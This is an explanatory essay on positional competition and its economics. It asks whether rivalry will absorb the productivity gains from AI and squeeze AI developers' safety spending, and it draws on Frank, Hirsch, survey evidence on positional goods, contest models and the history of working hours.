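# Will competition for rank absorb the productivity gains from AI and crowd out spending on safety?

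## Productivity gains, slack and competition for rank

A productivity gain lets a person, firm or state get more done with the same time, money or equipment. Artificial intelligence (AI) brings such gains to many kinds of work, including programming, legal research and marketing. People ordinarily expect these gains to make goods cheaper or life easier, but economists have described an important exception. When people compete for rank, everyone can become more productive without anyone moving ahead of the others, and the extra capacity goes into a more expensive competition. AI developers also compete with one another, and some of the precautions they take are voluntary. A company that needs more time or money to compete could cut those precautions.

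This worry combines two claims. The absorption claim is that people, firms and states will spend their gains from AI on competing for relative advantage, leaving rivals no better placed against one another. The crowding-out claim is that the race among AI developers will draw resources away from safety. Either claim could be true without the other. Law firms might put every hour that AI saves them into longer briefs without putting anyone in more danger. Or the buyers of AI might enjoy large and lasting benefits while developers skimp on testing to reach the market sooner.

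The term "crowding out" is ambiguous because spending on safety can fall as a share of a budget while rising in amount. If a developer's budget grows tenfold while the safety share drops from 10% to 5%, the developer spends five times as much on safety as before. Whether the public is safer depends on how much more dangerous the products have become, which budget figures don't measure.

### Where a gain can go

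Suppose AI lets the staff of a software firm do five days' work in four. The firm can keep the extra day as slack, meaning time, money or computing power that it can spare without losing its place to a rival. Staff might go home early, or review old code that no customer has complained about. The firm can also pass the gain to customers through a lower price or a better product. Or it can use the day to compete for rank, for example by preparing increasingly elaborate bids for a contract that only one bidder will win.

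Ordinary price competition removes slack without wasting the productivity gain. Once a rival with the same AI tools lowers its price, a firm has to follow or lose customers, so it gives up the spare day the tools had freed and the customers keep the money. The disappearance of slack is therefore poor evidence of a wasteful race, and showing waste requires tracing where the gain ended up. More elaborate bids can waste the gain. If every bidder doubles its effort, still only one gets the contract, and the buyer benefits only to the extent that the extra work improves what it buys.

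This distinction matters less for safety. A firm that used its spare day for extra precautions can no longer do so, whether the day went to customers through lower prices or into bids. The kind of price competition economists usually praise can therefore crowd out safety even when competition for rank absorbs none of the productivity gain.

### Positional and nonpositional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which divides the economy in two. The material economy covers output that workers can keep producing more efficiently without loss of quality. The positional economy covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or that crowding spoils. Hirsch never gave a compact definition, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) reconstructs one from his examples, which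 include Old Master paintings, leisure land and leadership jobs. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

Growth cannot supply more of such goods, so people compete for the same supply as they get richer. Hirsch described three possible results. A good with open access becomes crowded, as when a suburb loses its countryside to another suburb built beyond it. A good with restricted access goes to the highest bidder. When employers select applicants for desirable posts, the obstacle course gets longer, and applicants spend more years in education to reach jobs that earlier applicants reached with fewer. The third result is closest to the absorption claim, because applicants put in more effort while the number of posts stays the same.

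The economist Robert Frank, in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, gives the term a different meaning, which has become the usual one in economics. He calls a good positional if its value to its owner depends strongly on how much of it others have, and nonpositional if people value it mainly for its absolute amount. Most people, he reports, would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000 square feet over a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000. However, most would choose four weeks of vacation when others have six over two weeks when others have one. Housing is therefore a positional good and vacation time a nonpositional one, though Frank treats this as a matter of degree.

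*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a survey of 1,552 people in Germany in which income was more positional than leisure, as Frank would predict, but only a minority chose rank in either case. Respondents could also say they had no preference. For income, 32.8% preferred receiving 3,000 euros a month while others received 2,000 over receiving 4,000 while others received 6,000. For leisure, 25.3% preferred a 38-hour working week while others worked 41 hours over a 35-hour week while others worked 32. The gap is only 7.5 percentage points, but the true gap may be wider. Behringer and colleagues suspect that some respondents chose the larger income because they were short of money, and that some chose the longer week because they believe in hard work. The percentages are also hard to compare directly, because choosing rank meant giving up a quarter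 of one's income in the first question and three hours a week in the second.

A race does not require envy, however. Frank points out that a family which spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send its children to a below-average school, even if it does not envy them. Tyssedal draws a stronger conclusion from Hirsch, that people will compete wastefully for a good they want purely for its own sake if its supply is fixed. Two companies bidding for a single government contract roughly fit that description, and neither has to care about status.

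### Why unequal concern for rank produces a race

Concern for rank does not distort spending if it is equally strong for every kind of spending. Frank explains this with two rival nations that each divide their resources between armaments and domestic consumption. A nation that consumes less than its rival may suffer some discomfort, while a nation with weaker forces may lose its independence. Relative position therefore matters more in armaments than in consumption, so each government moves money into arms and the other matches it. Neither gains security, and both have less left for their citizens. If each nation minded falling behind in consumption as much as falling behind in arms, the penalty of having relatively poorer citizens would offset the attraction of an extra missile, and there would be no arms race.

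When one side spends to raise its rank, it lowers the relative standing of others, a loss economists call a positional externality. In Frank's account, this pulls resources away from whatever people value mainly in absolute terms. This suggests that competition endangers AI safety because customers and investors compare developers more keenly on capability than on safety. That difference could narrow, and if it disappeared, a developer would gain little by moving staff from safety work to capability work.

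Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg (1998), in *Are there Social Limits to Growth?*, found no general reason to expect people to spend a growing share of their money on status as societies get richer. Hirsch had expected positional goods to take a rising share of spending once people had enough food and clothing. But outdoing one's neighbours also costs more in a richer society, and some people will respond by buying ordinary comforts instead. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the share spent on status stays constant and only the amount rises. The share grows if ordinary consumption is a poor substitute for status, and shrinks if it is a good one. A large productivity gain from AI could therefore increase spending on competition for rank and still leave most of the gain for other things.

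### What a safety margin is, and why a voluntary one is exposed

Some safety work pays for itself. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot has to stop it from insulting customers, or nobody will buy it. A safety margin is the testing, delay, safeguards and research that a developer keeps beyond what its product needs to sell. For a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, this could include an extra month of checking whether a new model could help criminals break into computer networks, or research on controlling models that do not exist yet. Buyers see little of this work, and it uses skilled staff and computing power that the company could put into making its next model more capable. Several developers have pledged to keep such margins, but they still face this trade-off.

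The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the underlying problem in 1978 with an example from ice hockey, which a column in the Taipei Times (2005) retells. Players skated without helmets when they had the choice, but in secret ballots they nearly always favoured a rule requiring helmets. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which improves his team's chances, and he may think this worth some risk of injury. Opponents then take off their helmets too, which cancels the advantage and leaves everyone more likely to get hurt. A player who puts his helmet back on alone gives his opponents an advantage, whereas a rule that applies to everyone doesn't change any team's standing.

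*Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (Frank and Sunstein 2001) applies the same reasoning to safety at work. An employee who accepts lower pay for a safer job loses income and also falls behind other people's standard of living. When a regulation makes all employees buy the same extra safety, each gives up the income but none falls behind. People should therefore value a given improvement in safety more highly when everyone has to pay for it. American government agencies then valued preventing one death at about $4 million when they weighed the costs and benefits of a regulation, and Frank and Sunstein proposed raising this to between $4.7 million and $7 million. The exact range depends on how much relative income matters to people, which is hard to measure.

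By analogy, an AI developer that delays a release on its own bears the losses from the delay and may also lose its lead. If the law requires the same delay of every developer, each still bears those losses but keeps its place. A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor at once, and its main advantage over self-restraint is that it preserves their relative positions. This advantage shrinks if the law leaves out foreign rivals or if nobody enforces it. Voluntary safety margins can also survive competition. A developer with a comfortable lead has slack to spend on safety, and precautions may help a developer compete if its customers demand proof of safety.

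Hockey players risk their own heads, so they have good reason to vote for helmets. When an AI developer hurries, however, part of the risk falls on people outside the company, which is a hazard externality. So even if developers could agree on a rule among themselves, they might choose a weaker one than the public would want.

### The absorption claim applied to AI

In *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* (2025), Adair Turner argues that competition will absorb productivity gains from AI. Turner, who chaired the UK's Financial Services Authority from 2008 to 2012, thinks a large and probably growing part of economic activity is a zero-sum struggle for competitive advantage. His main example is litigation, where AI lets lawyers examine every precedent before they present a case. If the opposing firm does the same, neither side gains a lasting advantage, and the time AI saved has gone into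 more research. He makes a similar argument about marketing departments that use AI to target the same consumers more precisely.

The litigation example is plausible because only one side can win a lawsuit. Turner supports it by noting that employment and pay in commercial law have kept growing despite two decades of expert predictions that automation would shrink the profession. This growth fits the absorption claim, but growing demand for contracts and legal advice would explain it equally well. Thorough research by both sides may also help a judge reach a better decision, so some of the extra effort may be useful even if neither firm gains an advantage.

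The opposing view is that competition delivers most of the gains to consumers. Rivals can undercut a company that keeps the savings from AI for itself, and a company that improves a free service often cannot charge for the improvement. Turner accepts much of this. He expects AI to bring very large benefits at almost no cost to those who receive them, for example through drugs that become cheap once their patents expire. Such benefits add little to gross domestic product (GDP), which counts what people pay. His forecast of weak GDP growth therefore rests on both effort that rivals waste on one another and benefits that people get nearly free. These have opposite implications for human welfare but cannot be distinguished from growth figures alone.

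The same investment can protect a company's profits and benefit its users. Dan Davies, in *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, considers Google's plan to turn its search engine into an AI-driven "intelligent search box". He expects the product to save him time, but he would not pay for it, and Google would lose users at once if it tried to charge. To explain why Google would still spend so much on it, Davies describes a hypothetical company that earns monopoly profits of 100. The company will make a big investment if this keeps its profits at 90 when they would otherwise fall to 50. For the company, such spending only protects against rivals, but Google's users still get a better search engine. Brad DeLong, the economist who republished the essay, largely agrees, but adds that some of the advertising behind such services leads people into purchases they later regret. Neither Davies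 nor Turner measures the consumers' share of the gains, which probably differs a good deal between industries.

Four questions help explain what happened in a particular race, whether the rivals are employees, advertisers, armies or AI developers. The first is what they competed for. Competition has more room to absorb the gain when the prize is in fixed supply, such as a court victory, than when the market can expand. The second is where the gain went. It may have stayed with the rivals as slack, reached their customers or gone into further rivalry, and often it was split among these. The third is what happened to slack and, where lives or property were at risk, to safety. The amount spent and its share of the budget can move in different directions. The fourth is what limited the race. Rivals sometimes stop because the prize isn't worth more effort, and sometimes because their customers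 refuse to accept lower quality. In other cases only a common rule has held them back.

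## How competition for rank changes what a budget buys

Frank's comparison with an arms race explains why rivals spend too much on whatever determines their rank. It does not show how large the distortion is or what happens when both rivals become richer. A small model with invented numbers answers these questions for one simple case.

### Two rivals with equal budgets

Suppose two rivals each divide a budget of 100 between safety, s, and a rank good, r, such as weapons or the capability of a product. Each benefits from its own spending on both, and loses when the other spends more on the rank good. If R stands for the other's spending on the rank good, each rival's payoff is

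a ln s + b ln r − c ln R

Because of the natural logarithm, ln, each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. The weight a measures how much a rival values its own safety, b measures how much it values its own rank good, and c measures how much the other's rank good hurts it. In this example, a is 1, b is 3 and c is 2.

A rival that decides alone ignores the last term because it can't control R. It shifts money between safety and the rank good until one more unit would add the same in either use, which happens when a/s equals b/r. Safety then gets a/(a+b) of the budget, or 25, and the rank good gets 75. If the two rivals decide together and spend identically, r and R rise together, and the weight on the rank good drops from b to b − c. The best share for safety is then a/(a+b−c), or 50.

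Both rivals prefer the joint choice, but neither can reach it alone. The score s × r³ ÷ R² puts the outcomes in the same order as the payoff and is easier to read.

| A spends on safety | B spends on safety | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 25 | 1,111 | 4,219 |

If A raises its safety spending to 50 and B doesn't follow, A's score falls from 1,875 to 1,111. If both have agreed to spend 50 and B breaks the agreement, B's score rises from 2,500 to 4,219. The rivals therefore need an enforced rule, as Schelling's hockey players do.

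As in Frank's arms race, the distortion disappears if both goods are equally relative. Here c is two thirds of b, so two thirds of the rank good's value is relative. If the other's safety spending also counted against each rival with a weight of two thirds, the best joint choice would be 25, the amount each rival already picks alone.

### When the budget doubles

Suppose AI doubles what each rival can do, so that each has 200 to spend. The shares stay the same, with 50 going to safety and 150 to the rank good. Three quarters of the gain goes to the rank good without moving either rival ahead, but spending on safety still doubles. Both rivals are also better off, with scores of 7,500, partly because a third of the rank good's value is absolute. They still spend too little on safety, since each would spend 100 if they decided jointly.

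The race in this example absorbs most of the gain without reducing the amount spent on safety. The shares stay constant because of the logarithms, as they do in the simplest version of the model by Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg. Under other assumptions, the safety share could rise or fall as the rivals get richer, but a larger budget and a fixed desire for rank are not enough on their own to reduce the total amount spent on safety.

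A bigger prize for rank could cause safety spending to fall. If the weight b rises from 3 to 9 while the budget doubles, safety's share drops to a tenth and the amount spent on it falls from 25 to 20. With a doubled budget, the amount falls only if b rises above 7, so the attraction of rank must grow considerably to offset the larger budget.

The amount that goes to safety can fall much more easily when the resource being divided doesn't grow. Suppose the 100 units are days before a product launch instead of money. AI may help engineers get more done in a day, but it adds no days, so any increase in b takes days away from safety. A similar problem arises when specialists are scarce. If both rivals hire from the same small pool of researchers and their budgets double, wages may double too, and each rival then spends twice as much on a safety team of the same size.

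In *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*, Bosworth and Snower (2021) model growth in an economy where technology makes cars and clothes cheaper to produce, but being a good friend or parent takes about as many hours as before. People therefore shift from relationships, which benefit others, towards status goods, which make others feel poorer. Once status goods exceed a certain share of output, further productivity growth lowers welfare. A rough calibration for the United Kingdom suggests that this could happen in practice, though it doesn't establish that it has. The model initially assumes that status goods keep a constant share of what people buy. Bosworth and Snower consider this cautious because people tend to meet their basic needs before buying designer clothing and luxury cars.

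Safety spending can also rise too slowly to keep risk from increasing. If the risk depends on the ratio of the rank good to safety, doubling both, from 75 and 25 to 150 and 50, leaves it unchanged. But if the danger grows with the square of the rank good, the same doubling quadruples the danger while only doubling safety, so the risk doubles. A developer could then truthfully report record spending on safety while its products became more dangerous.

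### A contest for a fixed prize

In the allocation example, the rivals spend more on rank because they have more to spend. In many contests, though, the value of the prize limits spending. A company won't spend 200 to win a contract worth 100, however rich it is. Economists often analyse such contests with a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a bidder that supplies 60% of the effort has a 60% chance of winning.

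Let n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and let each unit of effort cost k. If one rival puts in effort x and the others together put in Y, its expected profit is

V × x/(x+Y) − kx

A rival gains from adding effort until the last unit adds as much to its expected prize as it costs, which happens when V × Y/(x+Y)² equals k. If all the rivals are alike, Y equals (n−1)x, and each one's effort is (n−1)V/(n²k). Multiplying by k shows that each rival spends (n−1)V/n², which doesn't depend on the cost of effort.

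| Contest | Each rival spends | Total spending | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, prize of 100 | 25 | 50 | 1/2 each | 25 each |
| Cost of effort halves for both | 25 | 50 | 1/2 each | 25 each |
| Cost of effort halves for one | 22.2 | 44.4 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 44.4 and 11.1 |
| Five rivals, prize of 100 | 16 | 80 | 1/5 each | 4 each |
| Two rivals, prize of 300 | 75 | 150 | 1/2 each | 75 each |

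Two rivals together spend 50% of the prize's value on trying to win it, a share known as dissipation. When AI halves the cost of effort for both, each puts in twice the effort for the same money and has the same chance of winning as before. On these assumptions, the contest absorbs the entire productivity gain but doesn't crowd out spending on safety, because neither rival spends more than it did.

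The rivals will still buy the tool. Suppose it costs 10. The first rival to buy it raises its expected profit from 25 to 44.4 before the fee. The other's profit drops to 11.1, but returns to 25 before the fee if it buys the tool too. Buying is therefore worth the fee whatever the other rival does. When both buy, each ends up with 15 instead of 25, because the tool leaves their profits before the fee unchanged and the seller collects 20.

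When new entrants bring the number of rivals to five, each spends less than before, but together they spend 80, and each one's expected profit falls from 25 to 4. That leaves a company little money for precautions that its customers won't notice. If the prize triples instead, each rival's spending also triples, and a company that can't raise more money has to cut other spending. Better AI may itself enlarge the prize, since leading a market is worth more when the product can do more.

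Luck plays a large role in the Tullock model, because a rival that puts in less effort still wins some of the time. If the greatest effort always won, two equal rivals would together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. The model also assumes that effort has no value except for winning. That is often nearly true of a losing bid, but research done in a race may have value even if a competitor finishes first.

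### Which goods people value for their rank

Rivalry pulls households away from safety only if people care less about relative safety than about relative income or housing. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway offered American students, faculty and staff choices like Frank's between houses or vacations. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) reports that on average 48% gave up some income to be ahead of others. Only 20% preferred one week of vacation when others had none to two weeks when others had four. Respondents cared most about rank in things like attractiveness and praise from a supervisor.

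The two returned to the subject in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005). They found health and safety among the least positional matters, according to passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Mea Culpa*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Frank's argument requires this pattern. They also found that respondents chose rank more often for public goods than for private ones, which counts against the idea that moving money from private consumption to the state would avoid competition for rank.

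A single choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so Alpizar and colleagues asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to choose repeatedly between two societies for an imaginary grandchild. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average person 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 to 200,000 over seven questions. The point at which a student stopped choosing B showed how much income he or she would give up for a better relative position. The researchers used this to calculate a degree of positionality, the fraction of the benefit from a little extra spending that comes from improved standing. It is 0 for someone who cares only about absolute amounts and 1 for someone who cares only about relative ones.

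The average was 0.45 for income. For goods that an employer would provide, it was 0.56 for housing, 0.55 for cars, and 0.41 for both insurance and vacation. The order matches Frank's classification, but the gaps are modest. Insurance and vacation, which economists usually treat as nonpositional, were also fairly positional.

The averages hide large differences between students. For income, 44% gave relative position little or no weight, while 31% still chose society B in the last question, where the grandchild earned a third less than in society A and was proportionally just as far below the average. These students had no obvious reason to choose B, unless they cared about the smaller gap in colones. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some students followed a simple rule to save effort, or wanted to see themselves as people who do or don't care about status. Excluding students who gave the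 same answer throughout widens the gap between housing and insurance, to 0.63 against 0.38. The gap may be wider still in daily life, where neighbours can see a house but not an insurance policy, than in a questionnaire, where both are equally visible.

Swedish evidence offers the closest comparison to a developer's choice between capability and safety. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (Martinsson, Johansson-Stenman and Carlsson, 2003) found in a representative sample that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety might be completely nonpositional. The version published in *Economica* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) makes the claim of complete nonpositionality only for leisure, though it still contrasts car safety with income and cars. Swedish buyers apparently compare their cars with their neighbours' but value a car's safety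 largely for its own sake.

The Costa Rican averages can replace the invented weights in the two-rival model, with housing as the rank good and insurance as safety. If a stays at 1 and b at 3, the rivals would jointly choose to spend 31 on safety instead of 25, a much smaller increase than the earlier one to 50. If insurance weren't positional at all, they would choose 43. Alpizar and colleagues similarly conclude that, if vacation stays untaxed, their estimates justify a tax of roughly 30% on cars and housing to offset the harm to other people's standing, and almost none on insurance.

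### Why workers might sell their safety

Frank has long argued that competition for rank leads workers to accept too much danger, and he restates this argument in *Should regulators care that we buy so many things we wish did not exist?* (2024), a reply to Cass Sunstein. Safety equipment costs money, so workers must choose between safer jobs and higher pay. In the standard account, they accept a risk only if the extra pay buys something they value more than the safety they give up. Milton Friedman and others used this reasoning to argue that regulators force workers to buy too much safety.

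Frank's answer depends on what workers buy with the extra pay. Many parents want a house near a better school, and one family can outbid another by taking a riskier job that pays more. When every family does this, house prices in the good districts rise, and half the children still attend schools in the bottom half. The workers have given up some safety without getting their children into better schools. A safety rule that applies to everyone reduces what each family can bid without changing which family bids most.

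Frank also tries to rule out other explanations of why countries have safety laws. Some critics of business say that powerful employers withhold safety equipment. Frank imagines a worker who would give up $50 a week for a guard rail on his lathe that costs $30 a week to maintain. If the employer installs it and cuts his wage by $40, each gains $10, so even a greedy employer should want the rail. Frank adds that safety law matters least at companies such as Apple and Microsoft, whose engineers work in far safer conditions than it requires, and most in low-wage trades where employers have less power. Others say that workers don't understand the dangers, but coal miners had watched relatives and neighbours die of black lung disease for generations.

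This argument by elimination has gaps. The guard-rail bargain works only if the employer can lower the wage, and a minimum wage may prevent that in the trades where Frank says safety law matters most. Job applicants also need to know which employers have working guard rails. The school example depends on how much of a school's value comes from being better than other schools. Part of that value is surely absolute, since better teaching helps a pupil whatever other pupils receive. But houses near the best schools are still scarce, and families can bid against one another for them.

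Kniesner and Viscusi tested the theory on American wages in *Value of a Statistical Life* (2005). They estimated how much extra pay workers receive for a higher risk of death, then accounted for each worker's rank in their state's wage distribution. This lowered the estimated value of preventing one death by 25% to 33%, whereas Frank and Sunstein had argued for raising it. Kniesner and Viscusi had already concluded in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2002) that regulators had no reason to adjust their figures for relative position.

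The result counts against Frank and Sunstein's numbers, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because wages show what workers accept when each chooses alone, and their claim is about what workers would pay for safety if everyone had to pay. A direct test would need workers to choose a level of safety for the whole group, as hockey players do when they vote on a helmet rule.

Another reply, *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, argues that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The case for placing a higher value on safety disappears if people compare their safety with that of others as keenly as they compare incomes, or if they are glad when their colleagues prosper. According to the reply, Frank and Sunstein's estimates imply that a worker would give up $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop colleagues from getting the same raise. Some people might do so, but others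 would pay to see their colleagues do well.

The surveys help Frank more on the first of these points, since they suggest that people compare safety less than income but don't measure how much people value a colleague's good fortune. In *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply*, the economist David Friedman offered as an objection that good health care is very important to him but that its value doesn't depend on what others receive. Frank readily agreed, in the exchange on Friedman's website, that health and safety are among the least positional things people want, and his theory depends on this being true.

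### Objections to the economics of rank

Frank's general remedy is a progressive consumption tax, which would tax what a family spends instead of what it earns, at rates that rise with spending. He argues that if all rich families built smaller houses, each would keep its rank and the state would have money for medical research or roads. Most of his critics oppose this tax, but several of their objections apply to any claim that competition for rank is wasteful.

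In a 2007 article for the Cato Institute, the economist David Henderson argues that Frank's categories are loose. Frank describes positional goods as things in fixed supply, yet he includes houses and cars, whose supply can grow. He treats leisure as nonpositional, although courtside seats at a basketball game are strictly limited. The objection to the labels is fair, because a category as broad as leisure mixes things that people compare with things they don't. Safety work probably does too, since customers can compare some of it. The two-rival model avoids this problem because it requires only that the value of one kind of spending depend more on comparison than the value of another.

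In a post on Frank's book *Luxury Fever*, Hanson first objected that Frank gave no evidence that the activities he wanted to tax involve more status-seeking than those he wanted to encourage. Guests at a barbecue notice an expensive grill, but they also hear about the host's holidays and interesting job. Hanson withdrew part of the objection within hours, after he found the surveys by Solnick, Alpizar, Carlsson and their colleagues. He then asked in *Against Makeup?* whether Frank's supporters would accept every policy the data supported. He thought it supported subsidies for safer devices, but also taxes on beauty products and an end to subsidies for sport and perhaps education. In figures that Offsetting Behaviour (2009) takes from Hanson's list, 57% of respondents treated hours of study for a test as positional, compared with 48% for an increase in income from $200,000 to $400,000.

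Some evidence suggests that people's behavior matches their survey answers. Frank cites Neumark and Postlewaite, who found that women were 16% to 25% more likely to look for paid work if a sister had married a man who earned more than their own husband. His evidence from housing is harder to interpret. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that he says standard theories predict. Frank attributes this to a cascade in which the rich build larger houses and those just below them follow. Henderson answers that mortgage rates fell from 12.7% to 7% over the same period. At the lower rate, the same monthly payment on a 30-year loan supports about 60% more debt, enough to buy much more floor space. But inflation was much higher in 1980 and eroded the real value of what borrowers owed, so the real cost of a mortgage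 fell by less than the rates suggest, if it fell at all.

Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional scarcity is real but argue that various mechanisms limit the waste without government help. They say Frank's case for taxation depends on the doubtful assumptions that voluntary arrangements fail to control the harm, that markets where a few winners take most of the rewards are widespread, and that government activity is much less positional than private consumption. Solnick and Hemenway's result on public goods gives some support to their doubt about the last assumption. How well voluntary arrangements work probably depends on the competition, because members of a club can agree on a dress code but candidates for the same job may never meet.

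Another objection is that spending on rank pays for progress. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, point to the Ford Model T, which cost $850 in 1909, when few people besides the wealthy could afford one. By 1924 the price was about $260, and nearly half of American households owned a car of this kind. Early buyers of mobile phones likewise paid for the experiments that later made phones cheap. McClure and Lee argue that a tax on such luxuries would have delayed the improvements that everyone now enjoys.

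Frank had replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2006, in a passage that McClure and Lee quote. He wrote that a consumption tax would move money from consumption to investment, and that the makers of capital goods innovate too. McClure and Lee doubt that the money would do as much good if invested, because producers learn what is worth making from what consumers buy. Neither side measures how much innovation the tax would prevent. The Model T shows that a good can confer rank at first and still bring lasting benefits, even when the price and purpose of early purchases give no reason to expect them. But the example is a poor guide to goods that improve little with further spending, such as a house near a particular school.

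Some critics object on moral grounds. The economist Donald Boudreaux argues that governments shouldn't base policy on envy, any more than on prejudice against foreigners. Frank answers that bank robbers act from greed, and nobody takes this as a reason to tolerate bank robbery. He also denies that envy is the main cause. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008) gives the example of job candidates who buy expensive suits for interviews. Other candidates then make a worse impression unless they spend more too, and once everyone has a better suit, their odds are the same as before. A candidate who loses the job loses a salary, which is a more tangible harm than hurt feelings.

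Henderson proposes testing Frank's claim that a tax on the rich would leave them no worse off by letting only people with high incomes vote on whether to raise their own taxes. If Frank is right, a large majority should approve, but Henderson predicts that they would overwhelmingly reject the increase. He is probably right about the vote, but Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, gives a reason why a rejection would prove less than Henderson supposes.

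Hopkins models people with unequal incomes who care how far their visible consumption is from that of others. If they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, everyone overspends, and the best allocation makes everyone better off. If they dislike being behind but also feel uncomfortable being ahead, the best allocation leaves the rich worse off. Hopkins compares the rich in this case to a factory that pollutes a river and suffers none of the effects downstream. Its owner would vote against paying for the pollution even if the harm were large. The equal rivals in the earlier example would both vote for a common rule, but a leader that loses little from the efforts of those behind it may have good reason to refuse one.

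### When safety spending protects other people

The workers Frank describes, and the families who depend on them, bear the danger those workers accept. An AI developer's haste also endangers outsiders, so household choices are an incomplete guide to a developer's choices.

The two-rival model can include these outsiders. Suppose the public gives each developer's safety spending a weight of 2, in addition to the developer's own weight of 1. Each developer still spends 25 when it decides alone, and the two still choose 50 each when they decide together, because neither decision includes the public's interests. Counting those interests along with the developers' raises the best amount to 75 each.

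But the public may also benefit from the rank good, since customers get something from a more capable model even when its developer built it only to stay ahead. If the public's benefit from the rank good also has a weight of 2, the best amount of safety falls back to 50. With a weight of 8 it is 25, the amount that each developer chooses alone. A race between AI developers could produce too little safety, or in principle the right amount, depending on how the danger to outsiders compares with the benefit to users, and surveys about houses and holidays can't measure either.

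## Working hours

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that within a century living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high, so people might need to work only fifteen hours a week. He considered whether competition for rank might interfere. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from the desire to feel superior to others, which he conceded might be insatiable. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn their energies to something other than making money.

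Incomes have grown roughly as Keynes forecast, but working hours have fallen far less than he expected. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses time diaries from 2004 to 2023, in which working-age Americans averaged 35.2 hours of paid work a week. That average includes weekends, holidays and some people who were out of work.

Western Europeans started cutting their hours later than Americans but have cut them further. Juliet Schor compares the two regions in *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, an excerpt from her 2025 book *Four Days a Week* published in Behavioral Scientist. Europeans worked longer than Americans until the 1960s. After that, European hours kept falling, while American hours levelled off and then rose. Schor calculates that since 1973 the United States has used less than 8% of its productivity growth to shorten hours, and that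 western European countries have generally used three to four times as large a share. Even in Europe, then, at least two thirds of the gain went to something other than free time.

### Why hours fell so little

People may work long hours to pay for medical care or a warmer house, which are worth having whatever the neighbours own, so long hours don't prove that people are competing for rank. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Timo Boppart and Per Krusell, 2020) explains the history of working hours without competition for rank. A higher wage means that a worker gives up more pay for each hour of leisure, but it also makes the worker richer and better able to afford leisure. If the second effect is slightly stronger, hours fall slowly as wages rise.

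Boppart and Krusell find that this is what usually happens. Across countries and over long periods, hours have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year. At 0.4% a year, a 48-hour week shrinks to about 32 hours over a century, a large drop but still more than twice Keynes's fifteen. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, people whose hours fall at this rate take about a fifth of the growth as free time, a share between Schor's figures for the United States and western Europe. The theory is less helpful in explaining why hours in the two regions diverged. Boppart and Krusell treat the lack of a downward trend in the United States since the Second World War as an exception, and a preference that people everywhere share can't explain why one country differs.

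Schor attributes the difference mainly to employers. American companies usually pay for health insurance by the person, so they save money by hiring fewer people for longer hours. An employee with one 40-hour job also has more to lose by defying the boss than an employee with two 20-hour jobs. Finally, extra hours from salaried staff cost the employer nothing, and 44% of American employees were on salaries in 2022. Schor once estimated that moving from hourly pay to a salary adds a hundred hours or more to a person's working year. People who would give up some pay for a shorter week usually have to change jobs to get one, and often lose benefits and prospects when they do.

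In Europe, stronger unions and laws on holidays have pushed toward shorter hours. This fits Schor's account, since unions give employees the power to win time off that employers would rather not grant. But it also fits an explanation based on rank, because a legal holiday applies to everyone, so nobody falls behind rivals by taking it. The success of such rules therefore doesn't show whether employees needed protection from their employers or from competition with one another.

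### Inequality and law firms

Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, looked for signs of competition for rank by comparing the hours of manufacturing employees with measures of income inequality in ten countries between 1963 and 1998. They drew on the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea that people try to copy the spending of those richer than themselves. If Veblen was right, people will work longer when the rich pull further ahead, because keeping up costs more. Bowles and Park found that greater inequality went with longer hours, and the estimated effect was large under a variety of statistical assumptions.

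We would expect this result if people care more about how their income compares with others' than how their leisure does, as most of the surveys suggest, but there are other possible explanations. Where unions are weak, pay is likely to be more unequal and employers are freer to demand long hours, so inequality and hours can rise together without either causing the other. Large pay gaps also make promotion more valuable. An employee who doesn't care what the neighbours own may still work late to win a post that pays twice as much. That would also be competition for rank, but through promotion rather than spending, and national averages can't separate the two.

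The prize is easy to identify in law firms, where junior lawyers, called associates, compete to become partners. Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor studied two large firms in the northeastern United States in *Rat Race Redux* (1996). Partners at these firms share the profits, so each loses money if a new partner turns out to be lazy. They can't directly observe how much an associate likes to work, so they treat long hours as evidence.

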